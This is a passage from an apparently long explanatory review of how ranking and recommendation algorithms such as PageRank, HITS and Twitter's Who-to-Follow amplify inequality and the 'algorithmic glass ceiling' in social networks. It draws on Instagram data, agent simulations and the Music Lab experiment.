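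PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, lets the walk continue indefinitely. In the usual settings, given in *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2021), the walker restarts at a randomly chosen person with probability 0.15 at each step and otherwise follows a random outgoing link. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If links had no direction and the walker never restarted, this share would be exactly proportional to degree. When links have a direction, the score also depends on who the followers are. A follower contributes more if they have a high score themselves and follow three people rather than three hundred. Personalised PageRank always restarts at the same user and recommends to them the people the walker visits most often (*Link recommendations*, 2022).

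Twitter's engineers described Who-to-Follow as using two random walks. The first, personalised to the user, found a "circle of trust" of accounts close to that user. The second moved back and forth between the circle and the accounts its members followed. An account's score in the second walk is roughly proportional to the number of circle members who follow it. Very popular accounts have followers in almost everyone's circle, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that the system recommended accounts in proportion to their follower counts.

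None of these rules uses any information about gender or other groups.

### Mixing organic and recommended links

Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau of Columbia University asked in 2018 whether such rules could still make a glass ceiling worse. Their paper, *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, combines a theorem about growing networks with a test on Instagram data.

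The growth model extends that of Avin and colleagues. It keeps the red minority, the blue majority and the colour test, in which newcomers sometimes reject a pick of the other colour, but changes how newcomers pick. According to *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks*, a detailed summary on the computer science blog The Morning Paper, a newcomer picks an existing member at random with probability η. Otherwise, the newcomer picks a random member and copies one of that member's links, which favours popular people because many links lead to them.

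In the version with recommendations, only a fraction ζ of links form this way. For the rest, a two-step random walk chooses the person to connect with, and the same colour test applies.

The theorem covers any red share r between 0 and ½ and any ρ between 0 and 1, where a lower ρ again means stronger homophily. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, states it as an ordering of the power-law exponents:

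β_rec(R) > β(R) > 3 > β(B) > β_rec(B)

Here β_rec is the exponent in the network with recommendations, and β is the exponent without them. A higher exponent means fewer people with very high degree. Recommendations therefore make highly connected red members rarer and highly connected blue members more common. The theorem gives the direction of the change but no single figure for its size. In the earlier worked case, where the exponents differed by 0.24, the ratio of red to blue members fell by 43 per cent for each tenfold rise in degree. If recommendations doubled that difference, the ratio would fall by 67 per cent.

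Like the earlier proof, this one first tracks the red share of all link ends. That share settles at some α below r in organic growth, and lower still when the network includes recommendations. Writing out the exponents directly leads to what Stoica calls a "big mess", so the proof uses a balance condition instead. Once the red share has settled, new links must add red ends in the same proportion as the network already has them.

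The amplification probably occurs because homophily affects a recommended link several times. Each link that the walk follows has already passed the colour test, and the person it reaches must pass the test again. If people ignored colour, the walk would have no homophily to amplify. Stoica similarly says in an interview in Mock's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* (2018) that these algorithms would not amplify any inequality between groups in a network without communities.

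### Women's share on Instagram

The Instagram test used data on about 554,000 users from 2014 and 2015, before the platform began suggesting accounts. The researchers counted likes and comments as links, ran Adamic-Adar and the two-step walk on the resulting network, and recorded how often each algorithm would recommend each person.

The published accounts of the results need careful reading. Columbia's own news report, Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, gives 52 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women as having received at least ten likes or comments. These two figures add up to 100, as do the 74 per cent for men and 26 per cent for women that Mock gives for recommendations. They are therefore probably the split between men and women among the people above a cut-off, rather than success rates within each sex. On that reading, women's shares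 were as follows:

| Group of users | By likes and comments | By Adamic-Adar recommendations | By two-step-walk recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| People with at least ten | 48% | 36% | 30% |
| Top 0.1 per cent | Accounts conflict | 26% | 28% |

Women make up 54 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent by likes and comments according to Martineau, and 52 per cent according to Mock. Neither figure fits Stoica's lecture slides, *Inequality in graph algorithms* (2020), in which men are a minority overall but make up most of the high-degree nodes. If both reports swapped the sexes by mistake, women's share would be 46 or 48 per cent, which would agree with the slides.

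The middle row exaggerates the algorithms' effect. Reaching the top 0.1 per cent took at least 320 likes and comments, but only 23 recommendations from Adamic-Adar or 12 from the two-step walk. Someone with ten recommendations from the walk was much closer to the top 0.1 per cent than someone with ten likes. The fall from 48 to 30 per cent therefore compares a broad group of users with a tiny one.

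Comparing groups of equal size is better, and women's share still falls steeply. Even if women were only 46 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent of users by likes and comments, they were 26 or 28 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent by recommendations. The top 0.1 per cent of the 554,000 users is about 550 people, too many for chance to explain such a difference.

How the researchers collected the data matters more. Pignolet, Schmid and Seelisch (2024), in *Gender-specific homophily on Instagram and implications on information spread*, reanalysed interactions from the same collection and described its limits. The crawl began with Instagram's founder and spread through lists of followers, so the starting point may have shaped the sample. The researchers inferred gender from first names, using only names that belonged to one sex at least 95 per cent of the time, and found 97 per cent accuracy in a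 small manual check.

The dataset also includes no more than five randomly chosen likes and comments per photo. A photo with 100,000 likes could therefore contribute no more links than a photo with five. A high degree in this network partly reflects how many photos someone posted, so the most connected users may not be the most popular ones.

### Why the majority lost ground

The theorem describes a glass ceiling for a minority, but women were the majority on Instagram. If men and women had been equally homophilic, the model would have predicted a glass ceiling for men.

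The explanation that Stoica and the other researchers gave is that men were more homophilic than women. Martineau reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with other men's photos as with women's, while the figure for women engaging with other women was 1.1. According to The Morning Paper, the difference remained after allowing for how much content people produced. When homophily is unequal, a minority can gain the advantage in degree, and the order of the exponents then reverses:

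β_rec(B) > β(B) > 3 > β(R) > β_rec(R)

Blue is still the majority here, but its exponents are now higher, so it has fewer people at the top. Recommendations again widen the gap in favour of whichever group was already ahead.

Pignolet and colleagues found that women were more homophilic than men, which appears to contradict this explanation. Women interacted with each other more than twice as often as with men, while men only slightly preferred each other. However, the study's homophily index does not adjust for group size, and women were about 55 per cent of the people who liked or commented.

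The two findings can both be true. Suppose that women's posts receive 53 per cent of all reactions, and that women give two thirds of the reactions to women's posts and 49 per cent of those to men's. Women then give about 58 per cent of all reactions. Given that share, women react to women's posts 1.14 times as often as expected by chance, and men react to men's posts 1.22 times as often, close to the 1.1 and 1.2 that Martineau reports.

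But the same arithmetic weakens the original explanation. With two groups, same-group reactions always exceed the number expected by chance by the same amount in both. The expected number is smaller for men, so dividing by it gives them the higher ratio. If Martineau's figures are ratios of this kind, men could have the higher one because they were outnumbered, without any stronger preference for their own sex.

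It therefore remains uncertain why men were ahead before the algorithms ran. They may have posted more, or the crawl may have favoured them. The reason does not affect the drop in women's share under the algorithms, because neither algorithm takes account of why someone has many links.

Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, looked for the same dependence on homophily in several people recommenders. They ran these on real social networks, with groups defined by gender or age, and on artificial networks in which they could set the minority's size and each group's homophily. Recommenders amplified a group's disadvantage in some combinations and reduced it in others. The Instagram result therefore does not hold for recommendation algorithms in general, and an auditor would need to know each group's homophily to predict which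 group will lose visibility.

### Switching the mechanisms on and off

Real networks combine preferential attachment with homophily, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. To separate their effects, Espín-Noboa and colleagues generated artificial networks with one mechanism, both or neither, and ran PageRank and Who-to-Follow on them.

Each network had 2,000 people and about 6,000 directed links, with a minority of between 10 and 50 per cent. In the full model, the chance that a person gains a link is proportional to their in-degree multiplied by a homophily value for the two groups concerned. A candidate with 4 followers and a homophily value of 0.9 has a weight of 3.6, for example, and is more likely to gain the link than one with 8 followers and a value of 0.1, whose weight is 0.8. Removing either factor switches off that mechanism. The researchers generated each combination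 of settings ten times and found the following for PageRank:

| How links form | Gini coefficient of the scores | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment only | About 0.5 | None |
| Homophily only | 0.3 to 0.8 | Often large |
| Both | 0.7 to 0.9 | Often large |

Networks with purely random links also had no group gap. The rich-get-richer effect alone thus makes individuals very unequal without putting either group at a disadvantage. Homophily affects both inequality between individuals and the gap between groups. For example, if a majority links mostly to a small minority, individuals can become unequal because many links go to few people.

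The direction of the group gap depended mainly on which group the majority preferred. When majority members preferred their own group, the minority was usually under-represented at the top, and when they preferred the minority, it was over-represented. In a statistical model of the average group gap under PageRank, the majority's homophily accounted for 61 per cent of the predictive importance, the minority's homophily for 31 per cent and the minority's size for 8 per cent.

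Espín-Noboa and colleagues conclude that when the majority is homophilic, a minority can improve its position by becoming more homophilic still. Oliveira and colleagues describe a homophily trap, in which more homophily can leave a small minority further behind. The findings differ because Espín-Noboa and colleagues fix the total number of links in their model, so a minority member who stops linking to the majority links to the minority instead. In the model of Oliveira and colleagues, a small minority loses more links to the majority than it gains within the group.

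These simulations are less informative about what the algorithm itself adds. Espín-Noboa and colleagues say that an algorithm "amplifies" or "reduces" a minority's representation when the minority's share of the top ranks is above or below its share of the population. The Instagram test instead compared the ranking with people's existing links. A minority could be under-represented by the simulations' standard even if PageRank ranked everyone exactly as their follower counts would.

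The artificial models were also fitted to four real networks. Preferential attachment alone best reproduced the pattern of PageRank scores in a physics citation network and a retweet network. The model with both mechanisms fitted better for links between American political blogs and for links between Wikipedia pages about American politicians, among whom women were the minority. These fits show which mechanisms can produce the observed inequality, but other processes could produce the same scores.

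### A ceiling or a constant gap

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also found that the group gap hardly depended on where they drew the cut-off. If a minority was under-represented in the top 5 per cent of the ranking, it generally remained so as the cut-off widened to about the top 80 per cent. They conclude that selecting more people from the list, such as the top 20 per cent instead of the top 5, does not improve a minority's representation.

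A gap of the same size at every cut-off would not be a glass ceiling, because the minority's share would not shrink towards the top. The evidence does not rule out a ceiling, however, because the result concerns only whether a minority is under-represented, fairly represented or over-represented. A minority that makes up 20 per cent of the population is still under-represented throughout if its share drops from 12 per cent to 4 per cent towards the top. The cut-off also accounted for 14 per cent of the importance in predicting the size of the gap at each level, so the gap did vary somewhat. It must vary near the bottom of the list, because it reaches zero once everyone is included.

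The networks were also small, at 2,000 people. The top 5 per cent is 100 people, and the top 0.1 per cent, where the Instagram researchers looked, would be two. In the earlier organic-growth example, the red share halved only among people with at least a hundred links, and few people would have that many in a network with three links per person. To find a ceiling, researchers would need to plot the minority's actual share at each cut-off in a much larger network.

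### HITS and PageRank

Different algorithms can treat the same minority very differently. HITS, which Jon Kleinberg published in 1999, also ranks pages or people by their links, and Stoica lists it with PageRank among the algorithms that can push minorities down in the ranking. It gives everyone two scores. A person's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the people who link to them, and a person's hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the people they link to. The algorithm updates the two in turn, rescaling each time, until the scores stabilize.

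A small example shows how this differs from PageRank. Suppose that six blue members all follow one another, four red members all follow one another, and nobody follows anyone of the other colour. Everyone starts with an authority score of 1. Each blue member's hub score is then 5, since they follow five people, and their new authority score is 5 × 5 = 25. Each red member's hub score is 3, and their new authority score is 9. The ratio between the groups' authority scores grows by a factor of 25/9 in every round, so after five rounds a blue member's score is about 165 times a red member's. The red members' share of total authority approaches zero.

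In PageRank, all ten people keep equal scores, and the red group holds 40 per cent of the total, the same as its share of the population. A PageRank walker follows only one link from each person, so someone who follows more people gives less to each. In HITS, someone who follows many well-regarded people adds their own full hub score to each of them, and a larger or denser group can reinforce its own scores without limit.

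Real networks have some links between groups, so a minority's HITS score would rarely vanish. Still, the example shows that strong homophily can be harmless under one ranking rule and severely harm a minority under another. It also fits the growth models, in which complete segregation removes the glass ceiling when groups no longer compete for the same newcomers. HITS restores competition by scoring everyone on one scale and repeatedly multiplying the scores.

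### Changing the rule or the network

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues examined both sides of this relationship. They first ran ordinary PageRank on four real networks and compared a protected group's share of the total score with its share of the members. They also measured how often each group linked to the other, where 1 is the rate that chance would produce:

| Network | Protected group | Share of members | Share of PageRank | Links to the other group, relative to chance | Links from the other group, relative to chance |
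|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books on US politics | Left-leaning | 47% | 46% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| US political blogs | Left-leaning | 48% | 33% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Computer science co-authors | Women | 17% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Political retweets on Twitter | Left-leaning | 61% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Under the same ranking rule, the protected group's loss ranged from one to fifteen percentage points across networks. Segregation alone does not explain the difference, because the book network was among the most segregated and had almost no gap. In the blog network, left-leaning blogs linked to right-leaning blogs far more often than the reverse, so the walk carried more of the score away from them than it returned.

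Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues then changed the ranking algorithm while keeping the same networks. They call a version of PageRank fair if the protected group receives a chosen share φ of the total score, for example its share of the population. One family of methods changes only where the walk restarts, favoring people whose links lead to the protected group more often. This fails if the protected group receives less than φ whichever person the walk restarts from, because no mixture of starting points can then reach the target.

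Another family of algorithms changes every step of the random walk. Suppose φ is one half and a person links to one red and four blue members. The walker goes to each of these five with probability 1/8, which gives the blue members one half in total. With the remaining 3/8 probability, the walker jumps to red members elsewhere in the network. Every person passes half of their score to each colour, so the red group receives half of the total whatever the network looks like. Later work in this direction includes *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025), which adjusts the weights of links, and *FairRARI* (2026), a framework for adding fairness requirements to PageRank.

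These methods show that a homophilic network does not by itself determine the ranking an algorithm produces from it, so keeping ordinary PageRank is a choice of one rule among many. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measure how far changing the rule moves the scores from their original values and call this a loss of utility, which assumes that the original scores were useful. If those scores partly reflected a biased pattern of links, some of the "loss" would be an improvement.

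Individual users can see skewed rankings even when a group's overall share of PageRank is fair. In the book network, the overall PageRank of left-leaning books was nearly proportional to their number. But when the walk restarted from one left-leaning book, other left-leaning books typically received 80 to 100 per cent of the score, and when it restarted from a right-leaning book, left-leaning books received 20 per cent or less. A recommender using personalised PageRank would therefore show most readers books from their own side. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that only the methods that correct every step guarantee the chosen share for every user.

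A minority group can receive a proportional share of the total score and still face a glass ceiling. In a network of 100 people, for example, 20 minority members might each receive 1 per cent of the total score, giving them a proportional 20 per cent together. If five majority members receive 10 per cent each and the other 75 share the remaining 30 per cent equally, the top five includes no minority members. Preventing this would require a constraint on the top of the list.

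### From recommendations to new links

In a static run, every recommendation counts equally, whether or not anyone would act on it. On Twitter, people were much more likely to accept a suggestion for a well-known account, so counting suggestions could understate how much the most popular users gain. It could also overstate the effect on groups if users ignored suggestions that reflected the network's existing divisions. These tests use stand-in algorithms because platforms such as Instagram do not publish their formulas.

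The two rankings in the Instagram test also cover different periods, since one is based on likes and comments accumulated over months and the other on links that people might add next. Even without an algorithm, those next links might have gone disproportionately to men, because popular people attract more attention. Measuring the algorithm's contribution exactly would require comparing the recommended links with those the same users would have formed without recommendations over the same period. The growth theorem makes this comparison in a model, but one cannot make it from a single snapshot of a real network.

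Merit can still affect the result even though it is the same in both rankings. If the men in the sample had more likes because they posted better photos, Adamic-Adar would still have recommended them more often. The test would correctly show that the algorithm widened the gap, but not how much of the original gap was unfair. Each accepted suggestion also changes the network that later suggestions depend on, so a single run cannot show whether such a gap would keep growing, level off or shrink.

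## Simulations of feedback over time

A ranking algorithm that runs repeatedly creates a feedback loop. It ranks people or posts, users respond to what they see, and their clicks, comments and follows influence the next ranking. Small early differences can then grow, even if they had nothing to do with quality.

This feedback loop is hard to study on a working platform. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) argue that even the owner of the most popular search engine could not run a clean experiment on it, because each ranking rule has lasting effects on the links and visits that the next rule uses. Researchers therefore simulate the loop. They can then record every post that the algorithm could have shown but didn't, and rerun the simulation with a single part changed, but they have to make assumptions about how users behave.

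### Six feeds of equally good posts

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small microblogging platform with 1,000 agents over 30 days. A fixed network built by preferential attachment gives agents about 20 links on average. Each hour, some agents become active and publish a post (probability 0.3), comment on one (0.5) or react to one (0.2). An agent who comments or reacts receives a feed of 12 posts from the past 36 hours and picks one at random. Posts therefore do not differ in quality, and agents differ only in their network position and in what they happen to see.

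The researchers compared six rules for choosing the 12 posts:

- **Chronological:** the newest posts on the whole platform.
- **Popularity:** the posts with the highest score from past reactions and comments, with the newest first in a tie.
- **Collaborative filtering:** the posts that were most liked among the 50 users whose likes overlap most with the reader's.
- **Followed, chronological:** up to 60 per cent of places go to the newest posts from accounts the reader follows, and the rest to the newest posts from the whole platform.
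- **Followed, popularity:** the same division of places, with popularity deciding the order in both parts.
- **Mixed:** a weighted score that combines recency, follow links, past likes and similar signals.

| Ranking rule | Gini coefficient of creators' exposure | Creators ever shown | Posts ever shown | Highest correlation of early popularity with later exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 0.32 | 99.6% | 38.5% | Not reported |
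| Popularity | 0.85 | 29.2% | 1.8% | Close to 1 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.26 | 100% | 99.4% | Below 0.03 |
| Followed, chronological | 0.37 | 100% | 93.1% | Below 0.15 |
| Followed, popularity | 0.73 | Nearly 100% | 74.3% | 0.77 |
| Mixed | 0.43 | 100% | 97.6% | Below 0.24 |

Under popularity ranking, seven in ten creators never appeared in anyone's feed, mostly because once 12 posts have a score, a new post with none ranks below them until one of the 12 is more than 36 hours old and drops out. By the second hour after posting, the correlation between the popularity a post had gained and its later exposure was already 0.98.

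In longer runs, the rich-get-richer effect operates among posts and hardly at all among creators. The share of creators ever shown under popularity ranking rose from 29.2 per cent after 30 days to 50.3 per cent after 60 and 66.5 per cent after 90. If every creator had an independent 29.2 per cent chance of being shown in each 30-day period, the shares after 60 and 90 days would be 50 and 65 per cent. A creator whose post succeeds gains no lasting advantage for the next one, so the creator Gini coefficient falls from 0.85 to 0.64 as more creators are shown.

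The result changes when posts from followed accounts are ranked by popularity. Compared with a chronological feed of followed accounts, the share of users reached by the best-connected 5% of creators rose by about 40 percentage points, while less connected creators generally reached fewer users. Global popularity ranking produced no such pattern. Each new post by an agent with 180 followers can enter 180 different lists of followed posts, so the creator Gini coefficient hardly changed in longer runs, falling from 0.73 to 0.71. After 90 days it was higher than under global popularity ranking. In a random network, which has no very well-connected agents, it was only 0.51 after 30 days.

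Feed length and the number of agents also affected the results. Under popularity ranking, halving the feed to six posts cut the share of creators ever shown to 15 per cent, and doubling it to 24 raised the share to 56 per cent. The number of agents mattered even more. Ten thousand agents write about ten times as many posts per hour as a thousand, but the chronological feed still shows only the newest 12. With ten thousand agents, even that feed had a creator Gini coefficient of 0.71 and showed only 45 per cent of creators. The coefficient for popularity among followed accounts rose to 0.93, partly because agents in the larger network also had ten times as many links. The coefficient for collaborative filtering stayed at 0.25.

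A high Gini coefficient can thus come from the ranking rule, the network, the length of the feed or the size of the platform. Morini and colleagues warn against attributing inequality on real platforms to the recommender alone. They also caution that the results of collaborative filtering look so equal partly because likes in their model are random. On real platforms some posts collect far more likes than others, and other studies have found that collaborative filtering then amplifies popularity.

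### Groups over many rounds

These agents belong to no groups, so the simulation cannot produce a glass ceiling. Fabbri and colleagues included groups in a simulation of people recommenders. They started with their sample of 500,000 Tuenti users and changed group labels and links to create four networks with different minority sizes and levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions from their friends of friends and added one link on average. No links formed in any other way, and none disappeared.

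Homophilic minorities received more than their share of exposure and the heterophilic minority received less. The starting networks suggest why. If everyone has the same number of outgoing links, the researchers' settings imply the following:

| Minority's share of users | Minority's links that stay within it | Majority's links that go to the minority | Minority's share of all incoming links at the start | Minority's exposure over 20 rounds |
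|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% | Above its population share and rising |
| 45% | 95% | 45% | 68% | Above its population share and rising |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% | Above its population share and rising |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | 23% | Below its population share and falling slightly |

In all four networks, the recommenders increased whatever advantage or disadvantage the minority already had, at a speed that depended on the algorithm. Collaborative filtering raised a homophilic minority's exposure quickly and then levelled off, while SALSA, the back-and-forth random walk used in Twitter's Who-to-Follow, was still raising it after 20 rounds. Adamic-Adar had only a small effect.

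Inequality between individuals grew in both groups in every network. In the network with a 10 per cent minority, the most-followed 1 per cent of minority members received more than three quarters of that group's exposure after five rounds. The minority as a whole gained, but most of its members received little of the gain.

Inequality also rose slowly when the system picked at random among friends of friends, because people with many followers were candidates in more of the draws. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) shows the same problem for recommended items. Even if every candidate in a list gets equal exposure, items that are candidates for more users get more exposure in total, so a random recommender is not a neutral baseline.

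Ferrara and colleagues varied homophily more systematically in *Link recommendations*. They generated networks of 1,000 people with a 30 per cent minority and tried every combination of homophily values for the two groups, in steps of 0.1. In each of 30 rounds, everyone accepted one suggested link and lost one existing link at random, which kept the number of links constant. Each person had about 30 outgoing links, so the 30 rounds replaced much of the network.

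Four of the five algorithms tested favoured people with high in-degree and raised the Gini coefficient. These were personalised PageRank, Who-to-Follow, a count of two-step paths, and a rule that suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user. The exception was Node2Vec, which lowered the coefficient. It uses random walks to place each person in an abstract space and suggests whoever is closest to the user. Two people can be close because they have similar surroundings in the network, even if neither is popular. A recommender that learns from network links therefore does not necessarily make popular people more popular.

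The researchers measured the minority's position by its share of the top 10 per cent in PageRank. When both groups had a homophily of 0.8, personalised PageRank, Who-to-Follow and the two-step count reduced the minority's share. When the majority's homophily was 0.7 and the minority's was 0.9, the same algorithms could increase it. Minorities that were more homophilic than the majority were mostly over-represented from the start, so these cases again fit the pattern of algorithms extending an existing lead.

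The result was different in heterophilic networks, where members of each group mostly followed the other group. The minority began over-represented, but its share then fell under the same three algorithms. This is probably because two steps through such a network usually lead back to one's own group, so the algorithms suggest majority members, who are more numerous, to one another. Overall, four of the five algorithms reduced the minority's share more often than they increased it. The share was measured at only one cut-off, which is not enough to tell whether the decline was a glass ceiling.

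### Professional posts on a Twitter-like feed

Algorithms that recommend people to follow change who is linked to whom, but a feed can disadvantage a group even if the links never change. *Authenticity and exclusion* (Akpinar and Fazelpour, 2024) simulates 1,000 researchers, 20 per cent of them in a minority, who post on a platform modelled on Twitter. Both groups are equally interested in professional posts but differ in their other interests. Members of the same group are four to five times as likely to follow each other as members of different groups.

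One of the ranking rules imitates RealGraph, a part of Twitter's published algorithm that predicts how likely one user is to interact with another. It gives the most weight to how often they have interacted recently. Majority members share more non-professional interests with each other, so they interact more, and the system then shows them more of each other's posts on every topic. Professional posts by minority members appeared 72 per cent as often as those by majority members, and the gap widened over time. Two other rules, random choice and matching posts to the reader's interests, also gave the minority less visibility in this network, but the gap did not grow.

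Most of the average gap comes from the network. Minority members have about 180 followers each and majority members about 340. Minority members also follow fewer accounts, so each post faces less competition in their feeds, which partly offsets the difference in followers. Given the follow probabilities, choosing posts at random would display minority posts about 75 per cent as often as majority posts. The interaction-based ranking therefore lowered this figure by only about three percentage points.

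The interaction-based ranking had a larger effect on who saw the minority's posts. Majority members were 45 per cent of the minority's followers. By the same calculation, they would account for about 30 per cent of views if posts were chosen at random, but they accounted for 15 per cent under the interaction-based ranking. The minority members who reached the majority tended to be those whose other interests resembled the majority's. An audit that counted only total views would miss most of this effect.

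### Language-model agents

In all of these simulations, fixed probabilities or rules determine what users do. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead gave 500 agents personas based on an American election survey and used a language model to choose what each would post, repost and follow. Over 10,000 steps, the Gini coefficient reached 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top 10 per cent of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers.

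Larooij and Törnberg conclude that attention can become this concentrated without recommendation algorithms or any optimisation for engagement, but their basic platform did rank posts by engagement. Each timeline had five posts from followed accounts and five from other accounts, and the platform favoured frequently reposted content when choosing the second five. When they chose those five chronologically instead, the Gini coefficients fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of about 203, although the average stayed at 6.9.

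If users had chosen whom to follow at random, the Gini coefficient for followers would have been only about 0.2. Engagement ranking therefore accounts for roughly half of the excess concentration in this simulation. The rest must come from how the agents behave and how the network grows. When an agent reposts something, its followers discover the original author and may follow that author too, which makes the author's next audience larger. Hiding follower and repost counts made little difference, so the concentration does not seem to depend on agents seeing who is popular. The simulation supports a weaker version of the researchers' conclusion, that a chronological feed would considerably reduce the concentration of attention but leave much of it.

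### Breaking the loop with random promotion

Researchers can also measure a feedback loop by interrupting it. Pandey and colleagues did this for search engines by giving unvisited pages a chance to appear near the top.

Their main simulation has 10,000 pages on one topic and 1,000 users who together make 1,000 visits a day. Each page has a fixed quality and lasts a year and a half on average. Its popularity is its quality multiplied by the share of users who have already visited it, so a new page starts at zero however good it is. Visits fall with position at a rate taken from the logs of the AltaVista search engine, so the first result gets about 32 times as many as the tenth.

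Under strict popularity ranking, most of the best pages were almost unknown for most of their lifetimes. The remedy is to fill each position with a randomly chosen unvisited page with probability r, and otherwise with the next most popular page. At r = 0.2, nearly all users knew of most of the best pages for most of the pages' lifetimes. Too much randomness displaces pages already known to be good, so Pandey and colleagues recommend an r of 0.1, starting at the first or second position. These settings raised the average quality of the pages users visited in most of the simulated communities. They made little difference where there were so many visits that users would have found the good pages anyway.

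The researchers also tested a simpler version on people. For 45 days, 962 volunteers used a website of jokes and quotations, ranked by how funny earlier visitors had found them. The volunteers were randomly split into two groups, and for one group new items entered just below position 20 instead of at the bottom. The proportion of "funny" votes was about 60 per cent higher in that group than in the other. This is evidence that popularity ranking had been hiding good material, at least on one small site, but the study did not measure how equally attention was spread.

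In this model, a web page that survives long enough eventually becomes as popular as its quality deserves, so popularity ranking mainly delays its success. In the model of Morini and colleagues, posts leave the feed after 36 hours, so a post that is overlooked in that time can't catch up later. Random promotion would still give more creators exposure in a feed of equally good posts, but it couldn't improve the quality of what readers see.

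### Assumptions about users

Fabbri and colleagues tested rules in which users accepted the first suggestion, picked one at random, or favoured those higher on the list. The choice of rule hardly affected the minority's exposure, and Ferrara and colleagues cite this result as a reason for having every user accept the top suggestion. But none of these rules depends on who is suggested, so they leave out the preference for well-known accounts that Su and colleagues found on Twitter. That preference would strengthen the rich-get-richer effect. Users may also prefer people from their own group, which Fabbri and colleagues left for later work.

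Morini and colleagues likewise left out the position effect, so their agents are as likely to choose the twelfth post in a feed as the first. Real readers favour the top of a list, which would probably concentrate attention further under popularity ranking. Creators in these models also never change what they post to suit the algorithm.

Few of the models' settings come from measurements. Morini and colleagues took the agents' active hours from Bluesky data but describe their main settings as plausible rather than calibrated. Akpinar and Fazelpour gave past interactions five times the weight of other signals, partly so that effects would appear within 10,000 steps. Their simulation is therefore better evidence that the gap grows than of how fast it grows. Ferrara and colleagues did not test their results on real networks. None of these researchers checked their predicted rise in inequality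 against the history of an actual platform.

In the May 2022 review *Effects of social recommendation*, Horta Ribeiro noted that evidence on the size of the algorithmic glass ceiling was lacking, perhaps because it is hard to separate from the ceiling that can arise as networks grow by themselves. Language-model agents have made comparisons with people easier in some respects, since researchers can show both the same posts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a simulation in which 13,835 agents saw real posts from X over 20 steps. Moving verified news higher in the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news posts did. The effect of adding posts had the same direction as in a similar study of human users, and a similar size for the amount of news added. The comparison with human users did not cover moving posts up the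 feed, or whether attention became more unequal.

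## Controlled experiments with popularity rankings

A simulation can assume that every post is equally good, but on a real site a popular song may simply be better than the rest. Randomised experiments address this problem in two ways. Some let the same items compete in several separate copies of a market. An item's merit is the same in every copy, so if a song finishes first in one and fortieth in another, merit can't explain the difference. Other experiments assign early success at random, so the recipients are on average no better than those who received none.

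These experiments test the rich-get-richer effect well, but they hardly test the glass-ceiling effect, because most rank songs, news stories or petitions rather than people, and few record anyone's group membership.

### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. Anyone who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads.

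The site randomly sent a fifth of its visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only band and song names, in random order. Everyone else went to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world kept separate download counts, which started at zero. About 700 people visited each world. The independent condition had about 1,400 so that Salganik and colleagues could split it into two world-sized halves and see how much they differed by chance.

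The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, which began in October 2004, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, arranged in a new random order for each visitor. In the second, which began that December, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. They could see the download counts in both versions, so the step from the grid to the sorted list comes close to isolating the effect of ranking. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the eight worlds:

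| | Unordered grid with counts | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor listened to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor listened to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, typical world | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, range | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every world with a sorted list was more unequal than any world with a grid. In the independent condition of the second version, where nobody saw any counts and the order was random, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19.

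The parallel worlds also show how much success depended on early chance events. Salganik and colleagues measured the difference, in percentage points, between a song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds, then averaged it over all pairs and songs. In both versions, the average difference was larger between worlds than between the two halves of the independent condition, so seeing what others had chosen made success less predictable. The average difference between worlds was also about 50 per cent larger with the sorted list than with the grid. That increase is less certain than the rise in inequality, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

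Merit still affected success, since the songs that did best in the independent condition rarely did badly in the other worlds and the worst rarely did well. Almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs varied most in their share of downloads. Averaged over eight worlds, the songs finished in nearly the same order with the sorted list as with the grid (a correlation of 0.93), so on average ranking did not favour a different kind of song. It increased the winners' lead and probably also made each song's share depend more on the world it was in.

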